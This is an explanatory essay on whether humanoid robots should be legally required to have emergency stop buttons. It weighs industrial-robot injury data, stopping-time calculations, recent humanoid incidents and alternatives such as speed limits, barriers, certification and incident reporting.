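Very few injuries from humanoids are on record, so most of the evidence on whether an emergency stop prevents injuries comes from industrial robots bolted to the floor. Those robots normally have an emergency stop already. Their accident records show what goes wrong despite the stop, but not how often it has prevented an injury, because workers who escape unhurt seldom appear in injury statistics.

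### Deaths and injuries from industrial robots

The main American count of robot-related deaths at work comes from *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023), by the NIOSH researcher Layne. Layne searched a national census of work deaths for words such as "robot" and "driverless" and found 41 cases in 26 years, or about 1.6 a year. By comparison, 5,070 people in the United States died of work injuries in 2024, according to Manufacturing Dive.

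Layne thinks the search missed some deaths, because the census had no separate code for robots and some of its descriptions gave little detail. NIOSH researchers had earlier reported 61 deaths for a shorter period, 1992 to 2015, according to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*. They may have counted more kinds of machine as robots.

Other studies cover injuries that people survived. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders and colleagues, 2024) uses the reports that employers must send OSHA after severe injuries such as amputations. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) reviews insurance claims, most of them for minor injuries. For more recent deaths, OSHA's *Accident Search Results* lists accidents under the keyword "robot" up to February 2024.

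| Source | Period | Cases | Fixed robots | Mobile robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | 34 | 7 |
| Sanders and colleagues | 2015–2022 | 77 severe accidents | 54 | 23 |
| Suresh and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 1,076 claims in Ohio | 937 | 64 (75 unclear) |
| OSHA | January 2019–February 2024 | 20 accidents, including 8 deaths from injuries | Not listed | Not listed |

These figures mostly cover fixed industrial robots, and none of the four sources counts humanoids separately. Data from abroad have a similar bias. South Korea recorded 369 robot accidents between 2009 and 2019, more than 95% of them in manufacturing, according to *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*.

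The mobile robots are probably a better guide to humanoids, though still a poor one. Sanders and colleagues found that mobile robots mainly broke people's legs and feet, while fixed robots mainly cut off fingers or broke bones in the head and torso. A humanoid could cause both kinds of injury because it has hands that can pinch and a body that can run into someone, and it can also fall over.

Robot-related claims in Ohio fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020, even though factories worldwide were installing many more robots each year. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have helped. That is plausible, but those standards cover guards and risk assessments as well as stops, so we can't tell from the decline how much the stop button contributed. Deaths did not fall. Layne counted 19 in the first half of the study period and 22 in the second, although deaths per robot probably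 fell because the number of robots was growing.

### Accidents in which a stop button could help

An emergency stop is most useful when a robot has trapped someone and a colleague is close to the button. In 2021, an engineer at Tesla's factory in Austin, Texas, was working on three robots without realizing that one was still on. It pinned the engineer against a surface and drew blood from the engineer's back and arm. The engineer got free after another worker hit the emergency stop, according to Fortune (2023), which relied on The Information's interviews with two unnamed witnesses. The stop did not prevent the injury but probably kept it from getting worse.

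Running machinery also trapped the victim in 25 of the 41 deaths in Layne's study. The published figures don't show how many of these people had a colleague nearby, or how many lived long enough for a stop to help, so nobody can calculate how many lives a faster response would have saved.

A stop button across the room doesn't help someone working alone who can't reach it. In 1979, a robot arm struck and killed a worker at a car plant, the first robot-related death in the United States. The robot kept running, and nobody found the victim for 30 minutes. A control within reach from every side of a humanoid would give a lone worker a better chance of stopping it, but someone with a head injury or both arms pinned could not use it.

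Even more of the deaths, 24 of the 41, involved maintenance. At least 12 of those workers were clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. The usual protection during maintenance is a lockout rather than a stop button.

*FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, by Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, describes a 2015 death in which the victim apparently did not use the available emergency stop. A driverless forklift at a water-bottling company in Washington State halted and sounded an alarm because its sensors had detected an object. Investigators believe a worker then knelt under the raised forks to pull away a piece of plastic. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift restarted by itself, and the forks came down and crushed him. The manufacturer's instructions already required workers to use the emergency stop first. A law requiring a stop button would not have prevented his death,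 but a ban on automatic restarts might have.

A sudden blow usually injures a worker before anyone can react. Among the Ohio claims, an object or machine struck 301 workers and caught or compressed another 144. A hand-operated stop is most likely to help in the second group, about 13% of all claims, because a person may be trapped for more than an instant. Many of the other claims had little to do with a moving robot. Workers strained themselves in 222 cases, for example by lifting robot parts, and the robot had no power in 202 cases.

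The position of the control matters too. An Ohio worker reached under an automated guided vehicle for a safety switch, and a wheel ran over the worker's hand.

### How much time someone has to press the button

Suppose a robot arm is moving at two meters per second toward a worker one meter away, so it will reach the worker in half a second. A colleague who sees the danger needs one second to react and press the stop button, and the arm then takes 0.3 seconds to stop. The arm hits the worker half a second before the colleague presses the button.

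If the arm slows steadily once the stop takes effect, the distance it travels is:

d = v × (t + s / 2)

Here v is the arm's speed, t is the time before the stop takes effect, and s is the time the arm needs to slow down. For this arm, d is 2 × (1 + 0.15), or 2.3 meters. The colleague's button would prevent contact only if the worker were at least that far away.

The table repeats the calculation for other speeds and reaction times. The 0.25-second reaction time is for a colleague who is watching closely with a thumb already on the button. The 0.06 seconds is roughly how long the light curtain and safety controller in the Siemens cell took at their slowest.

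| Arm speed | Colleague nearby (1 second) | Thumb on the button (0.25 seconds) | Light curtain (0.06 seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 meters per second | 2.3 m | 0.8 m | 0.42 m |
| 1 meter per second | 1.15 m | 0.4 m | 0.21 m |
| 0.25 meters per second | 0.29 m | 0.1 m | 0.05 m |

When a robot moves at high speed, only the sensor or an unusually alert colleague can stop it in time to protect a worker one meter away. At 0.25 meters per second, an ordinary colleague also has time to press the stop button. A speed limit therefore makes the button more useful, and a law that required only the button would miss much of the button's potential benefit.

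People have less time to press a stop button when a humanoid is falling. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) collected 126 hazardous events involving humanoids from research papers, demonstration reports and online videos. These are not injury records, and some of the events may not have hurt anyone. The most common type was a fall onto a person, with 18 cases. In the videos, robots went from a slipping foot to a dangerous sideways lean in about 1.2 seconds. A colleague who pressed the button one second after the slip would have about 0.2 seconds left, and a stop command cannot hold up a robot that has already lost its balance.

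### Humanoid cases on record

The best-known legal case is Robert Gruendel's lawsuit against his former employer, Figure AI. *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) reports that he filed it in a federal court in Northern California on November 21, 2025. Because it is an employment case, a court could decide it without ruling on whether the robots are safe.

Gruendel alleges that Figure's F.02 robot produced dangerous forces in impact tests. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that the alleged forces were more than double those needed to break an adult's skull, and Mike Kalil's *'Skull-Cracking Force'* puts them at more than 20 times the human pain threshold. The suit also describes a malfunctioning robot that punched a steel refrigerator door, narrowly missing an employee. Futurism reports that the gash in the door was a quarter of an inch deep, while Robotics and Automation News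 reports three-quarters.

The allegations also concern the emergency stop. According to Mike Kalil's summary, Figure dropped a certification for the stop and removed another safety feature because an engineer "did not like the aesthetic". Employees allegedly worked close to the robots without the required barriers, training or reliable stop controls. Gruendel's lawyers say the company fired him days after his most direct complaints, according to Newsio (2025).

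Figure denied Gruendel's allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. No court appears to have ruled on the allegations. If they are true, a legal duty to certify the stop would have kept the company from abandoning the certification. But a stop button would do little to protect someone from a punch that can break a skull, so the alleged test results are a better argument for limiting the robot's force than for requiring a stop.

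The other documented cases are mostly kicks. In December 2025, a Unitree G1 kicked an engineer while copying a person's movements during a test in China, according to OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025). The kick caused pain, but the summary mentions no lasting injury.

On June 1, 2026, a robot performing martial-arts moves at an amusement venue in Xinjiang kicked a boy in the abdomen. He was not seriously hurt. The robot was probably a G1 and was performing near children without clear barriers, according to the AI Incident Database. Nobody has established why it kicked him. His mother criticized the staff for responding slowly, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*.

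In a more serious case that came to light that August, a Unitree humanoid giving a martial-arts demonstration at a science museum in Hubei kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, and she lost four teeth. Her family settled with the museum's operator, according to OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026). The OECD's incident monitor generates its summaries with AI, so some details of both its cases may be inaccurate.

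An attendant with a stop button probably could not have prevented any of these kicks, because a leg swings too quickly. Keeping the audience out of reach would have protected both children. The cases also overrepresent accidents at shows, because people film robots there and share the videos, while a fall behind a warehouse fence may never become public.

### The case for requiring a stop

Supporters can accept that a stop button prevents few blows and still want one on every humanoid, because people nearby need a way to stop a robot that is crushing someone or keeps walking after a fault. By then, other protections have already failed. The Tesla engineer's escape shows that a button can work in that situation.

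The control is also cheap compared with a severe injury. Suppose a certified button and its wiring cost $200 per robot, or $2 million for 10,000 robots. In Ohio, the six robot claims for permanent total disability averaged about $678,000 each. Preventing three such injuries would pay for all 10,000 buttons, even without counting the victims' pain. This argument is weaker for a stop that lowers the robot safely, because developing and testing one would cost far more than a button.

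A requirement would also create a clear duty. An inspector would only have to check that the robot had a stop and that the stop had passed its test, without building a case under the General Duty Clause. Careful makers would also benefit, because they would no longer compete with companies that saved money by leaving the stop out.

Public trust is another reason to require a stop, though the evidence for it is indirect. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. The question was about AI in general. People who fear that outcome may not be especially afraid of a warehouse robot, and a stop button on its back would not reassure them about AI models. People would probably be more willing to work beside a robot they can stop, but they should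 be given that reassurance only if the stop works.

### The case against

Critics worry first that a stop button may give people a false sense of safety. Seeing one may persuade a manager to remove a fence or a parent to let a child stand closer, although ISO 13850 allows an emergency stop only as a supplement to such protection. The button can also create hazards. Six of the events in Wen's collection were mishaps during a stop or restart, such as a delayed stop or a robot that moved too far when it started again.

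Wintermeier (2026), in *Why calling for a ‘kill switch’ is the wrong way to think*, makes a related objection about AI models, arguing that large models run on many connected systems that no single switch controls, and that the metaphor of a switch hides the human decisions behind oversight. The first point has little force against a button on a humanoid, because the motors and battery are all in one machine. The second applies much more directly, since in the forklift case the machine had a working stop but the procedure for using it failed.

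Klaassen and Frazier, also writing about AI models, warn that lawmakers have left unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. A law can easily answer these questions for an emergency stop on a robot: anyone nearby may press it, it halts that robot, and a reasonable fear of injury is enough. The questions are much harder for a remote disable or a government order that could stop thousands of robots at once. Those powers also carry the greatest risk of misuse, as the wrongly disabled cars showed. A legislature could therefore require the emergency stop now without requiring a remote disable.

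The most serious objection to acting soon is that a law might fix the wrong design in place. The NFPA 79 standard once did this by requiring an immediate power cut. Its committee could correct that in a routine revision, but a statute stays in force until a legislature changes it. Sárosi also found that humanoid safety researchers had been slow to take up the main safety standards, so lawmakers might have little tested engineering to draw on.

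This is a good argument against requiring robots to cut power, but a weaker one against requiring a result, such as a maximum stopping distance. Waiting is also risky, because makers are selling thousands of humanoids whose stops no outsider has tested. Lawmakers could require a reachable stop control on new robots fairly soon and add the limits on falling once a laboratory has a reliable test.

The term "kill switch" could make even that politically difficult. Wintermeier reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has backed the creation of an AI kill switch through an executive order, while President Trump has opposed it as unnecessary regulation. That dispute concerns AI models, but a robot bill that used the same term might face the same opposition. Its sponsors would do better to call the control an emergency stop.

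### What other measures would add

A required stop would compete with other safety measures for makers' money and regulators' attention. Several of them address the recorded injuries more directly.

| Measure | Injuries it could reduce | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on speed and force | Hard blows and crushed fingers | Slower work, and little effect on falls |
| Separation from people | Most contact during normal operation | Technicians still have to go in |
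| Certification before sale | Injuries from untested designs | No finished test for balancing robots |
| Insurance | Injuries at sites where an insurer demands precautions | Too little data to price the risk |
| Incident reporting | Repeats of an accident that has already happened | Someone may have to get hurt first |

**Speed limits** work before anyone notices a danger. The energy of a moving limb rises with the square of its speed, so a three-kilogram leg carries 24 joules when it swings at four meters per second but only 1.5 joules at one meter per second. A slower limb could have made a great difference to the girl in Hubei. Limiting walking speed does much less to make falls safer, because most of a fall's energy comes from the robot's weight and height.

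Separating people from robots has the strongest support in the injury data. Layne concludes that the most effective way to prevent accidents with traditional robots is to use guarded areas, together with a complete power shutdown and lockout during non-routine work. The Texas Department of Insurance also recommends barriers, sensors that stop the robot when someone enters, emergency stops, and lockout. But barriers don't protect workers who bypass them. Manufacturing Dive reports that running machinery killed a supervisor at a GE Appliances factory in Alabama in 2024, and that OSHA found the company had let workers bypass the machines' safety doors.

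An automatic response can replace some of the fencing. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Agility Robotics' newest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner. Nobody has to press a button, and the robot is already low if it later loses power. The sensors still have to detect the person early enough for the robot to finish kneeling.

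Certification would require an independent laboratory to test a robot before it is sold. The laboratory could check the robot's force, balance and stop together, while a rule requiring a stop button would not. Certification would also make it harder for a company to drop a safety feature late in development, as Gruendel alleges Figure did. But a certificate's value depends on the test behind it, and no test yet exists for how a balancing robot should stop.

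**Insurers** could charge employers less for using safer robots, but robot claims in Ohio are probably too small for this to have much effect. They cost $8.3 million over 20 years, or about $415,000 a year, in a state insurance system that covers more than 250,000 employers. Insurance is more promising for museums and amusement parks that put on robot shows, because an insurer that might have to pay for a child's injuries has good reason to require a barrier before it covers the event.

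Incident reporting would be the easiest measure for regulators to introduce, because it doesn't depend on a new engineering test. The federal Bureau of Labor Statistics has taken a small step by adding a code for "autonomous or robotic system failure" to its classification of work injuries, starting with 2023 data. The code alone doesn't show whether the robot was a humanoid or whether anyone tried to stop it. Workplace statistics would also leave out an injury to a child at a museum and near misses such as the alleged punch to the refrigerator.

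A better report would record whether a stop control was within reach, whether someone pressed it, how long the robot took to stop and whether it then fell. Makers of networked robots could also report the stops that worked. Regulators would then know how often pressing the button prevents an injury, a figure missing from decades of robot statistics.
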